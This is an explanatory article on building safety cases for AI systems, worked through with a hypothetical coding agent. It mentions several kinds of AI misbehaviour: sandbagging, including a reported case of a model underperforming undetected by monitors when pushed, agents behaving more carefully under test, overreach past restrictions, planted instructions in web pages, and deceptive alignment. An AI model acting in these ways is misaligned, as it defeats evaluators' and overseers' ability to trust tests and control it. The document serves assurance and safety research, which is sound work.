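# Structured safety cases for AI systems: sub-claims, falsifiers, counterclaims and the acceptance of claims

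## What a safety case is and how its argument is drawn

A safety case is an argument, organised into explicit claims and backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices, usually because someone else, such as a regulator, a board of directors or a buyer, has to decide whether the system may go ahead. Since 2024 governments and AI companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The wider term "assurance case" covers the same kind of argument about any property, such as security or reliability.

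In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objective is the safety requirement that the developer believes the system meets. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective, and the evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results or expert reports. They also sketch a case for an imaginary model open to anyone with a free account. Its objective is a probability below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope allows for a year's improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and once that allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new case.

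Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software with little supervision, work on its customers' systems. The top claim, which the whole case has to establish, is "In deployment Y, for the next six months, coding agent X leaks or destroys customer data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks." Agent X, deployment Y and the six months are the scope, and the rate is the objective. The company has no argument or evidence yet, so the claim is only an assertion. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A company with no data on leaks therefore can't pass by pointing out that nobody has found a leak.

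A safety case must also justify what it counts as "safe enough". If agent X handles a million tasks a month, a rate just under the limit still allows nearly 100 tasks a month with lost or leaked data. Whether that is tolerable depends on the customers, the data and the cost of lowering the rate, and no test result can settle it. British regulators apply the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, whoever owns the risk may stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

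### Checklists, benchmark scores and system cards

Much of engineering still relies on checklists, and some of them work very well. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which list 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Developers show that they have met each one. Investigators have traced some serious aircraft incidents under this regime to faulty requirements, but none to faulty software. However, the guidelines lack an explicit reason why these 71 objectives are enough. A developer who wants to use a different method must therefore justify it without knowing what purpose the original served. The missing rationale also matters for new types of system, whose developers have no comparable safety record to rely on.

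In a safety case, the developer has to supply that missing reason in terms of results. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) puts this in the slogan "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried".

A benchmark score is at most one piece of evidence in a safety case. A high score for fixing bugs has little bearing on whether agent X will delete a customer's database. Even a high score on a test of careful data handling needs a supporting argument that the test tasks resemble the work in deployment Y and that the company tested the agent with the same permissions it will have there.

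System cards come closer. AI developers publish these documents alongside a model to describe its risks, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Feakins and colleagues find that the risk arguments in them are implicit. For example, a developer presents evidence that a model withholds help with weapons, but leaves the reader to work out how far this shows that the model is safe. Older industrial safety cases had the same fault. Rushby quotes three researchers who reported in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial case they studied to "pull out" its argument, which often turned out to be convincing.

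A developer's safety framework is a company-wide policy for managing risk across all of its frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting.

### From British industry to frontier AI

Safety cases developed in British safety regulation. The nuclear industry began writing them after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation required them from 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. Disasters at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974, which killed 28 people, and on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167, led other hazardous industries towards the same approach. Rushby reports that notifiable accidents in the British offshore industry then fell by more than 75% within a decade, although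 a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Early safety cases were mostly prose. From the late 1970s, nuclear engineers who were struggling to fit computer-controlled shutdown systems into them asked for an explicit argument linking evidence to goals. In the early 1990s researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw such arguments, while the London consultancy Adelard developed Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). GSN's users agreed a common standard in 2011, and the current version is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

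Safety cases began to be extended to frontier AI in 2024, when AISI, now the British government's AI Security Institute, started sketching them for models more advanced than any that then existed. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included the idea in their plans for high-capability models.

Safety cases do not transfer easily to AI systems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that classical safety cases presuppose a system built to a specification, whose behaviour its engineers understand. Developers of large models discover many capabilities only after training. When a company builds on somebody else's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, which could invalidate a six-month claim about agent X within hours.

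Feakins and colleagues also argue that most AI researchers treat the safety case as a justification to write at release, whereas safety engineers start it with the first design decisions and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and the tests before release are only one step. This criticism seems right for companies that train models. It applies less to a company that rents agent X and has no say in its training, though that company still chooses the agent's permissions and tools.

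### Toulmin's data, claim and warrant

Both notations resemble a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. In his stock example, somebody claims that Harry is a British subject and, when asked for grounds, offers as data the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda. A challenger can accept this and still ask why it supports the claim. The answer is the warrant, which *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) gives as "A man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject."

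The "generally" leaves room for the claim to be wrong even when the data are right. Toulmin therefore added a qualifier, which expresses how strongly the data support the claim, and rebuttals, which are the exceptions. He also added backing, the grounds for believing the warrant itself, which in Harry's case would be the law on nationality. For agent X, the data might be a clean test report, and the claim that its rate of data loss in deployment Y is low. The warrant would be that behaviour in the tests is a good guide to behaviour in deployment, and the backing would be the company's reason for thinking so.

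Authors disagree about how much Toulmin influenced the field and whether his influence was good. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces every safety-argument notation back to him. Bloomfield and Bishop, who worked at Adelard, recall arriving at a similar approach "somewhat independently". Rushby regards the influence as unfortunate. In classical logic, one can check that a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what the premises are about. Toulmin, who was concerned with contested fields such as ethics and aesthetics, gave up this separation between the validity of an argument and its subject matter.

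Rushby's objection is a good one for aircraft software, where engineers presumably share most of their premises, but it looks weaker for frontier AI. AISI lists wide disagreements among researchers, including over whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them. A format that requires each side to write down its warrants is useful when people dispute the premises themselves.

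### Drawing the argument in GSN and CAE

A GSN diagram consists of labelled shapes joined by arrows. CAE has fewer kinds of shape and leaves more to the accompanying text. The table lists the core GSN elements with their nearest CAE equivalents. The last four matches are looser than the first three.

| GSN element | What it holds | Nearest equivalent in CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim, in one sentence that is true or false | Claim |
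| Strategy (parallelogram) | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it | Argument |
| Solution (circle) | A reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report | Evidence |
| Context | A definition or document that limits what a claim covers | Explanatory text attached to a claim |
| Assumption (oval marked A) | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | A claim with no support |
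| Justification (oval marked J) | The author's reason for a claim or a choice of strategy | Text in the argument, or a side claim |
| Undeveloped goal (rectangle with a hollow diamond below) | A claim for which the author has given no argument | A claim still awaiting support |

GSN has two kinds of arrow. A "supported by" arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to a strategy, another goal or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An "in context of" arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. SCSC forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. A context or assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, while a justification applies only to that element.

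Four nodes are enough to start a diagram for agent X:

- Goal G1 is the top claim, that in deployment Y, for the next six months, the agent leaks or destroys customer data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.
- Context C1 is "Deployment Y: the repositories, credentials and tools on access list L".
- Goal G2 is "Agent X leaks or destroys customer data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks of test suite T".
- Solution Sn1 is "Results report for test suite T".

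An "in context of" arrow joins G1 to C1. One "supported by" arrow joins G1 to G2, and another joins G2 to Sn1.

By drawing the arrow from G1 to G2, the author asserts that the truth of G2 is enough to establish G1. It isn't enough here, because the customers' tasks may be harder than the test tasks, or the supplier may replace the model in the third month. The author could add a strategy, "Argue from test behaviour to live behaviour", to at least make the step visible. The author could also state the assumption that the model's version stays fixed for six months, which is one of the things the step depends on. A further goal, "The tasks in suite T are representative of the tasks in deployment Y", could be added and marked as undeveloped until someone has compared the two sets of tasks.

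GSN does not require the author to do any of this. Rushby objects that an author may join a goal directly to its sub-goals without a strategy, in which case different readers may supply different reasons for the step. He describes CAE as stricter, but Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* also makes the argument element optional where the approach is straightforward or the audience understands it well. Few inferences about what an AI system will do are understood well enough to leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety template in which evidence sits directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument between them.

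"Side-warrant" is a convenient name for the stated reason why a set of sub-claims, or a piece of evidence, is enough to support the claim above it. CAE users write it as a side claim attached to that step of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits side claims for brevity, but warns that a real case would need to state and justify them.

Rushby reports that the researcher Patrick Graydon found three different readings of contexts. On the first, C1 states as fact that the agent's live permissions match list L. On the second, it only supplies extra information. On the third, which Graydon prefers, it defines what "deployment Y" means. If the author meant C1 as a fact but the security team takes it as a definition, nobody checks the permissions.

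Otherwise the two notations differ mostly in emphasis. CAE's arrows point upwards, from the evidence to the claim, and its users tend to write longer justifications, whereas GSN's users put more of the argument into the diagram's structure. An argument can be unsound in either notation. SCSC states that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and that readers must judge whether the support is adequate.

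### Defeaters and acceptance, in plainer words

The core elements record support for a claim. The assurance literature calls doubts about a claim "defeaters". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) defines them as sources of uncertainty or doubt about some part of a safety claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) includes a systematic search for defeaters in its method for building assurance cases. Version 3 of the GSN standard has separate symbols for challenges and for confidence.

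"Falsifier" is a plain term for a defeater in testable form, which is an observation, named in advance, that would show a claim to be false. One for G1 would be a six-month log showing that the agent had destroyed customer data in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. "Promotion" is a plain term for what the literature discusses as acceptance, and means raising a claim's status, for example from proposed to supported and then to accepted. G2 might become "supported" when a sound test report arrives, while G1 stays "proposed" until someone has argued that the test results apply to the customers' systems.

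## Breaking a top claim into sub-claims

The step from G2, agent X's record on test suite T, to G1, its behaviour on customers' systems, is too large to judge at once. An author can make it easier to judge by wording the top claim precisely, then dividing it into narrower claims until a test report, a log or an expert review can settle each one.

### Wording the top claim

Suppose the company's first draft is "The model is safe." Nobody could say what evidence would count for or against this. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* rejects "the system is adequately safe" as a starting point for the same reason. One of Adelard's sample claims, "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation", is a little better because it names a system and a phase. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks*, Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015) write claims in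 the form P(X, C, E), meaning that object X has property P in configuration C and environment E. The company's claim also needs a threshold and a duration.

The draft claim should cover the whole system, not just the model. A model can't delete a database until somebody connects it to one. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems as combinations of models, ordinary software, hardware and human operators, and argues that a general-purpose model can't cause harm by itself. For the coding agent, the system boundary should include the model version, its standing instructions, the tools it can call and any monitor that can stop it. If the company later switches off the monitor, the claim no longer describes the running system.

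The company then has to define "safe" as the absence of an event that somebody could recognise, such as the agent leaking or destroying customer data. It also has to decide beforehand whether data counts as destroyed if the agent deletes a table and an engineer restores it from a backup ten minutes later. This narrower definition leaves out other risks. An agent that never loses data could still write insecure code, and the company would need a separate claim about that.

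"Never leaks or destroys customer data" would be too strong, since no finite number of tests could establish it. The company therefore needs a rate. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows claims to state probabilities, such as a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴, which is the same as agent X's limit if each task counts as one demand. The claim must also define a task, because splitting each job into ten smaller tasks would cut the rate tenfold while customers lost just as much data. The limit could apply either to the share of tasks that go wrong or to the underlying probability that a task goes wrong. In a deployment with only 5,000 tasks in six months, a single loss is a share of 2 in 10,000, even if the underlying probability is far lower. The underlying probability is the better choice here, because the company wants to know how the agent will behave,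 and the observed share depends partly on luck.

This threshold is separate from the company's confidence in the claim. If the company is 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the claim should include the 1 in 10,000 threshold but not the 95%.

The environment is deployment Y, defined so far as the repositories, credentials and tools on access list L. The definition should also cover the kinds of work customers assign and the people who can put text in front of the agent. An agent that browses the open web will meet more hostile text than one that reads only the company's code.

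Authors easily forget to state how long a claim must hold. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, imagine an electrician who argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. The list looks complete, but the bulb might burn out next week. The paper fixes this by defining "OK" in the top claim as working now and for a specified time. For agent X the period is six months, and the claim needs a start date, because otherwise "the next six months" keeps moving forward.

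These repairs turn "The model is safe" into "Over the next six months in deployment Y, coding agent X will leak or destroy customer data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks."

### The five building blocks

Safety case writers used to divide claims in whatever way seemed natural to them, which made cases hard to compare. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) analysed real cases and derived five standard steps from them: concretion, calculation, decomposition, substitution and evidence incorporation. Netkachova and colleagues report that these steps captured most of what writers had expressed in cases from the defence, medical, financial and nuclear sectors. They also add rules for joining the steps. A claim may connect to other claims only through an argument, not by a direct arrow, and each claim has exactly one argument supporting it.

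Each block has a side-warrant to justify the step. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write the relationship as

side-warrant ⊃ (all sub-claims ⊃ parent claim),

where ⊃ means "implies". This is logically the same as

(side-warrant ∧ all sub-claims) ⊃ parent claim,

where ∧ means "and". A side-warrant is therefore one more thing that has to be true, and it needs support like any other claim. Authors tend to draw it off to one side, which makes it easy to overlook.

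**Concretion** replaces a claim with a more precise version. G1 might become "From 1 January to 30 June, the average probability that a task in deployment Y ends in a data-loss event, as defined in document D, is below 1 in 10,000 for agent X, version 4.2." The side-warrant is that the precise version still means what the original meant, so document D must include everything customers would regard as leaking or destroying their data. If D leaves out the deletion of backups, the company could prove the precise claim even though the original was false.

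**Calculation** derives a number in the parent claim from numbers in the sub-claims. The company could divide its limit of 1 in 10,000 among the causes of data loss, where "loss" means leaking or destroying data.

- Mistakes: agent X loses data through an error in ordinary work, such as running a clean-up script in the wrong folder, in fewer than 5 in 100,000 tasks.
- Planted instructions: agent X loses data by following instructions that an outsider hid in a file or web page, in fewer than 3 in 100,000 tasks.
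- Overreach: agent X loses data by getting around a restriction in order to finish its task, in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks.
- Other causes: agent X loses data in any other way in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks.

The four limits add up to 10 in 100,000. The side-warrant is that every loss falls under at least one of these headings and that the rates can be added. Adding them cannot understate the total risk, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

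**Decomposition** divides a claim over the parts of something, such as components, hazards or periods of time. Suppose that customers in deployment Y assign three kinds of work: bug fixes, database changes and server configuration. The company can then split the claim about mistakes into three, each stating that the rate is below 5 in 100,000 for one kind of work. The side-warrant is that every task belongs to one of the three kinds and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. A limit on rates carries over because the overall rate is an average of the three rates, weighted by how much of each kind of work customers send, and an average can't exceed the highest of them. A limit on totals would not carry over, because three kinds of work with four losses each would all satisfy "fewer than five losses" but add up to twelve.

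**Substitution** replaces a claim about one object with a claim about another object that is equivalent for the purpose. The company can't observe the next six months of database changes, so it argues from agent X's results on the database tasks in test suite T. The side-warrant is that agent X loses data no more often on the live tasks than on the test tasks. This holds only if the tests match deployment Y in their tasks and permissions, and the agent doesn't behave more carefully when it can tell it is being tested. Most of the doubt in the whole case probably concerns this side-warrant.

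**Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to the evidence that directly supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby want this claim to stay close to "something measured", for example "Agent X lost no data in 80,000 database tasks from suite T." The side-warrant concerns where the results came from. The tested agent must have been version 4.2, the scoring program must be able to detect a loss, and nobody may have dropped failed runs from the report. The company needs a claim about "something useful", in this case that the probability of a loss on such tasks is below 5 in 100,000. Inferring this from the test results is a separate step that needs its own statistical justification, so a reviewer can accept the test report and still dispute the conclusion.

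The direct argument from G1 to G2 required a loss rate below 1 in 10,000 on suite T. The fuller argument requires a rate below 1 in 20,000 on the same suite, because mistakes are only one of the ways to lose data. Dividing the claim into causes makes the testing harder only because the first version ignored the other causes.

### Checking the division

A reviewer will want to know whether the sub-claims cover every case. If an author divides a claim by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-warrant that the list includes all the hazards and that the argument deals with them both individually and in combination. Combinations are easy to miss. A password that grants too much access and a malicious instruction in a public code library may each do no harm for months, but an agent that has the password and reads the instruction could empty a database.

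An author can always complete a list of sub-claims by adding "everything else", as the fourth sub-claim above does. This leaves no logical gap, but somebody still has to find evidence about causes that nobody has named. For agent X, the most realistic source would be a log of every loss in an earlier, smaller deployment, whatever its cause. Without such a log, the company should admit that the claim about other causes has no support rather than quietly treat the rate as zero.

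Overlap matters less than completeness when an author adds rates. If a planted instruction leads the agent to get around a restriction, the loss counts under two headings, so the total is too high, which errs on the safe side. Overlap is much more serious when an author multiplies rates. Suppose access controls fail to stop 1 in 100 dangerous commands and a separate monitor also misses 1 in 100. Multiplying gives 1 in 10,000, but only if the two fail independently. If both rely on the same login service and it goes down, both fail at once. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from operating systems, where keeping programs apart in memory and keeping them apart in time are logically distinct, but the same core software may enforce both.

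#### Deductive and suggestive steps

In a deductive step, the parent claim must be true if the sub-claims and side-warrant are true. In an inductive step, as Bloomfield and Rushby use the term, they only make the parent claim more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with an example by Michael Holloway of NASA. A father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. He learns that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely and has nothing happening in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. These facts are reassuring, but Tim might have passed his test only last week. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists develop a separate theory of how safely young men drive, with accident statistics and risk factors. The father would then only need to show that the theory is credible and applies to Tim.

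Nobody has an equivalent theory for coding agents. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that finding such reasons after the fact may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, because these systems lack the kind of design that could supply them. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments for AI will have to combine deduction with statistical and other weaker forms of reasoning. These difficulties could be seen as a reason not to demand deductive steps here.

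Distinguishing suggestive steps from deductive ones still seems worthwhile, because an author can turn a suggestive step into a deductive one by stating what is missing. "Agent X lost no data in testing, so it will lose little in deployment" is suggestive. It becomes deductive, apart from the statistics, once the author adds "Agent X loses data no more often in deployment than in testing." That claim may well be false, and the company may have little evidence for it, but it gives a reviewer something definite to investigate. If the author can't say what is missing, *Assurance 2.0* suggests adding an unsupported side-warrant that reads "something missing here", which doesn't reduce the doubt but makes it harder to forget.

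However, an author could make any bad argument deductive by adding the side-warrant "if the sub-claims are true, then the parent claim is true". A side-warrant is useful only if somebody could find evidence for or against it without already knowing whether the parent claim is true.

#### "All of these" and "any of these"

All four sub-claims of agent X's claim have to be true. The same applies when a claim seems to need only one of several supports. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a system with two redundant subsystems, A and B, where either is enough for safety. If an author writes "A is working or B is working", arguing only for A is not enough, because nobody knows in advance which one will be working, and the two might interfere when both are. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore split the claim into three cases: both work, only A works, and only B works. The system has to be safe in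 all three. The author presumably also needs a reason to believe that A and B will never fail together.

They apply the same rule when an author offers two alternative arguments in case a reviewer dislikes one. If either were enough, the author could develop the first and leave the second blank, which would defeat the purpose of having two. They make an exception for reusable templates. Suppose the company writes one template for many customers, with the claim that engineers can restore any deleted file within a day. For some customers this holds because they keep daily backups, and for others because the agent works only on a copy. The template can include an "any of these" step, since the author will fill in whichever branch applies.

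Arguments against a system also commonly use "any of these". To show that agent X loses data too often, a critic needs to find only one cause with a rate above 10 in 100,000. Refuting one of the company's sub-claims is not enough. If mistakes turn out to cause 6 losses in 100,000 tasks instead of 5, the company's argument fails, but the top claim might still be true, because the other causes might be rarer than their limits allow. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that, in general, one can't infer that a conclusion is false because its premises are false. That inference is valid only if the sub-claims are necessary for the top claim as well as sufficient.

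### The 2024 cyber inability template

The sub-claims an author needs also depend on why the system is supposed to be safe. Early work on safety cases for frontier AI largely followed Clymer and colleagues' 2024 classification of arguments. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument is that it couldn't do so given the safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument is that it could cause the harm but consistently behaves well. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that the developer has reason to trust.

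Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, based their cyberattack template on inability, the argument that a model lacks the capability to cause harm, because they considered it the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument. Developers were already relying on it, often without saying so, whenever they released a model after it had done badly on tests of dangerous skills. The template spells out that reasoning in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation.

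Its top claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Unlike agent X's claim, this one contains no number. Goemans and colleagues argue that nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, and that attaching one to test results would make the methods look more rigorous than they were. This is reasonable for rare catastrophes, which have few or no past cases to count. A company whose agent performs a million tasks a month is better placed to use a number.

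The template first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Every attack is one or the other, so Goemans and colleagues assume the division is complete and treat that assumption as needing no evidence. This is logically sound, but only because "novel" covers everything that isn't conventional. That includes attacks nobody has thought of, which the developer can't test for. The template therefore supports its claim about novel attacks with plans to monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the case when one appears and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that harm might spread faster than anyone could respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't effectively withdraw them.

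For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The worked example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The system "uplifts" this person if it lets them perform as well as someone in a higher tier, starting with a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues recommend evaluating at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. This leaves the developer with far fewer attacks to test, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for AI. A model could fail at tasks an apprentice finds simple and still succeed at some that experts find hard.

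No developer can ethically test its model on a real power grid, so the next level replaces each risk model with proxy tasks. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. One set tests finding weaknesses and the other tests exploiting them. To set thresholds, the developer also has to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only a search engine. Experiments can supply these baselines, although paid volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system does badly.

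The developer then chooses evaluation settings. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the system's help. In an automated evaluation, the system attempts the tasks as an agent, alone or with hints from an evaluator. The template includes both because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker working with a chatbot.

The last part of the argument concerns the results. If the system scores below the apprentice baseline in every setting, the developer still has to show that it could not have scored higher. The template gives two reasons why it might have. The evaluators might not have tried hard enough, for example by not giving the system good prompts, useful tools or extra training on similar tasks. Or the system might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues assume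 there are no other important reasons.

The main steps of the template are decompositions and substitutions, and the argument depends mostly on the substitutions. For example, a low score on practice challenges stands in for an inability to help attack real infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues suggest that uncertainty over whether an analysis is complete may be the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. The template's lasting contribution is probably its list of conditions that must hold before a low test score is reassuring.

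### What replaced inability

The template's central premise, that the system lacks the dangerous skills, no longer holds for leading models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. That was enough to defeat an inability argument, because the developer must show that the capability is absent. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it judged Astra to have met its Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

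The evidence included a perfect score on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, which is far beyond what the template's apprentice could do.

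OpenAI therefore based its argument for release on safeguards, and divided the risk differently, with one branch for malicious users and another for unauthorised actions by the model. Under the 2024 classification, the first branch relies mostly on control, together with training the model to refuse, and the second relies on trustworthiness, with monitoring in case that fails. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once, so refusals alone could not support a claim that misuse is rare. The argument also needs the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI describes, and some reason to think that an attacker who gets past one layer won't get past the rest.

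The new division needs the same checks as any other. For example, an outsider might plant instructions in a web page that a user's agent reads. The user isn't malicious, and the model may be following what look like legitimate instructions, so it isn't obvious which branch covers the case. OpenAI reports that Astra resists planted instructions much better than its predecessor, but lists this result separately. A full safety case would need a side-warrant explaining where such attacks belong.

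Inability arguments remain available for weaker models and for skills that leading models still lack, but even there, one part of the template is out of date. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform deliberately without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted, and OpenAI finds it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But a developer who wants to rely on a low score now needs positive evidence that the model was trying.

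A safety case for Agent X could not have relied on the claim that the agent is unable to cause harm, because its job requires it to be able to change customers' files.

### Hazards first or capabilities first

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, object to the starting point of such templates. In established safety engineering, a team first describes the system and its setting, then identifies hazards (potential sources of harm). It estimates the probability and severity of each harm, eliminates the hazards it can and reduces the risk from the others. Someone with authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety argument comes out of this work and explains it. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases in the AI field tend to start from an argument about dangerous capabilities, and so risk becoming paperwork that merely confirms a decision to deploy.

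In Feakins and colleagues' own GSN example, the top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two hazardous events, one involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. They split the argument for each into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For the weapons hazard, they reason that a developer can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds a further technique, then records and accepts the remaining risk. A reviewer can see why each safeguard is there. However, the example is only a sketch, and its two hazards come from existing AI safety work, so it doesn't show that a hazard-first method would find anything the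 capability-first authors missed.

Habli and colleagues make the related complaint that work on frontier AI safety cases considers a model's capabilities apart from any particular deployment. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen causes harm only if someone with bad intentions and a laboratory can use it. Claims about capability therefore often contain hidden assumptions about society, which an author ought to state separately and defend.

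The best defence of starting with capabilities is that developers often can't list the hazards until they know what a model can do. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can also change with its size, prompts and further training. An engineer listing the hazards of a jet engine already knows what the engine is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. A finding that the model lacks some dangerous skill would cover thousands of deployments, including ones nobody had foreseen.

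The York criticism also overstates the cyber template's faults. The template's risk models, which specify attackers, methods and targets, are a form of hazard identification, and Feakins and colleagues concede that what AI researchers call a threat model appears to be the same thing as a hazardous event. Goemans and colleagues also propose standard hazard-analysis techniques for checking that their list of risk domains is complete. Only the criticism about timing still holds, because a case written at release comes too late to shape the model.

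However, much of the defence depended on the model lacking the dangerous skill. Once a model has that skill, safety depends on who has access, which tools the model can use and how quickly someone can stop it, and these differ between deployments. A developer with a newly trained model should probably still test its capabilities first, because the results show which hazards to look for. A company about to deploy a capable model in a known setting should start with the hazards.

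For agent X, this would change the argument. A team that began by listing what customers could lose would soon list their passwords and access keys. If the agent copied a key into a public file, no customer data would have leaked yet, and the mistake might not count as a loss under document D. But a stranger could use the key a month later to take everything, outside any task the agent performed. The company would have to widen its definition of a leak before dividing the claim further. It might also decide to give the agent keys that expire after an hour, which would reduce the risk more than any rewording of the claim.

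## Falsifiers: stating what would defeat a claim

The company now has a top claim for agent X, a set of sub-claims and a side-warrant for each step. It should decide what would prove each of these wrong before it collects much evidence. People who have worked on a system for months tend to notice whatever supports releasing it (confirmation bias). A bad result is much harder to explain away if the company has already said it would count against the claim.

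### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) takes his definition of a defeater from the philosophical theory of knowledge. A defeater is a claim that would make a belief unjustified if the believer came to accept it, even if the belief is true. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice sees a clock that reads two and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The defeater here is the claim that the clock has stopped.

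The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from its grounds. Later authors added undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence or premises. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* (2013) illustrates all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Tweety may be a penguin, which rebuts the conclusion. Tweety may be a bat, which undermines the premise. Or Tweety may be a bird too young to fly, which undercuts the inference even though the premise is true.

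Agent X could face defeaters of each kind:

- Rebutting: "In a pilot with the same permissions, agent X destroyed customer data in 40 of 10,000 tasks." This is a direct reason to think that the top claim is false.
- Undercutting: "Agent X can tell that suite T is a test, and takes more care there." The test results may be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to live work.
- Undermining: "The scoring program checks that each database table still exists, but not that it still contains any data." The report of no losses may simply be wrong.

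If the rebutting defeater holds up, the company has to change the agent or weaken the claim. The other two defeaters leave open whether the claim is true, so the company needs better evidence or a better argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes qualitative defeaters as binary, either refuting their target or leaving it unchanged. That seems too coarse for a broken scoring program, which refutes nothing about the agent but removes a reason to trust it.

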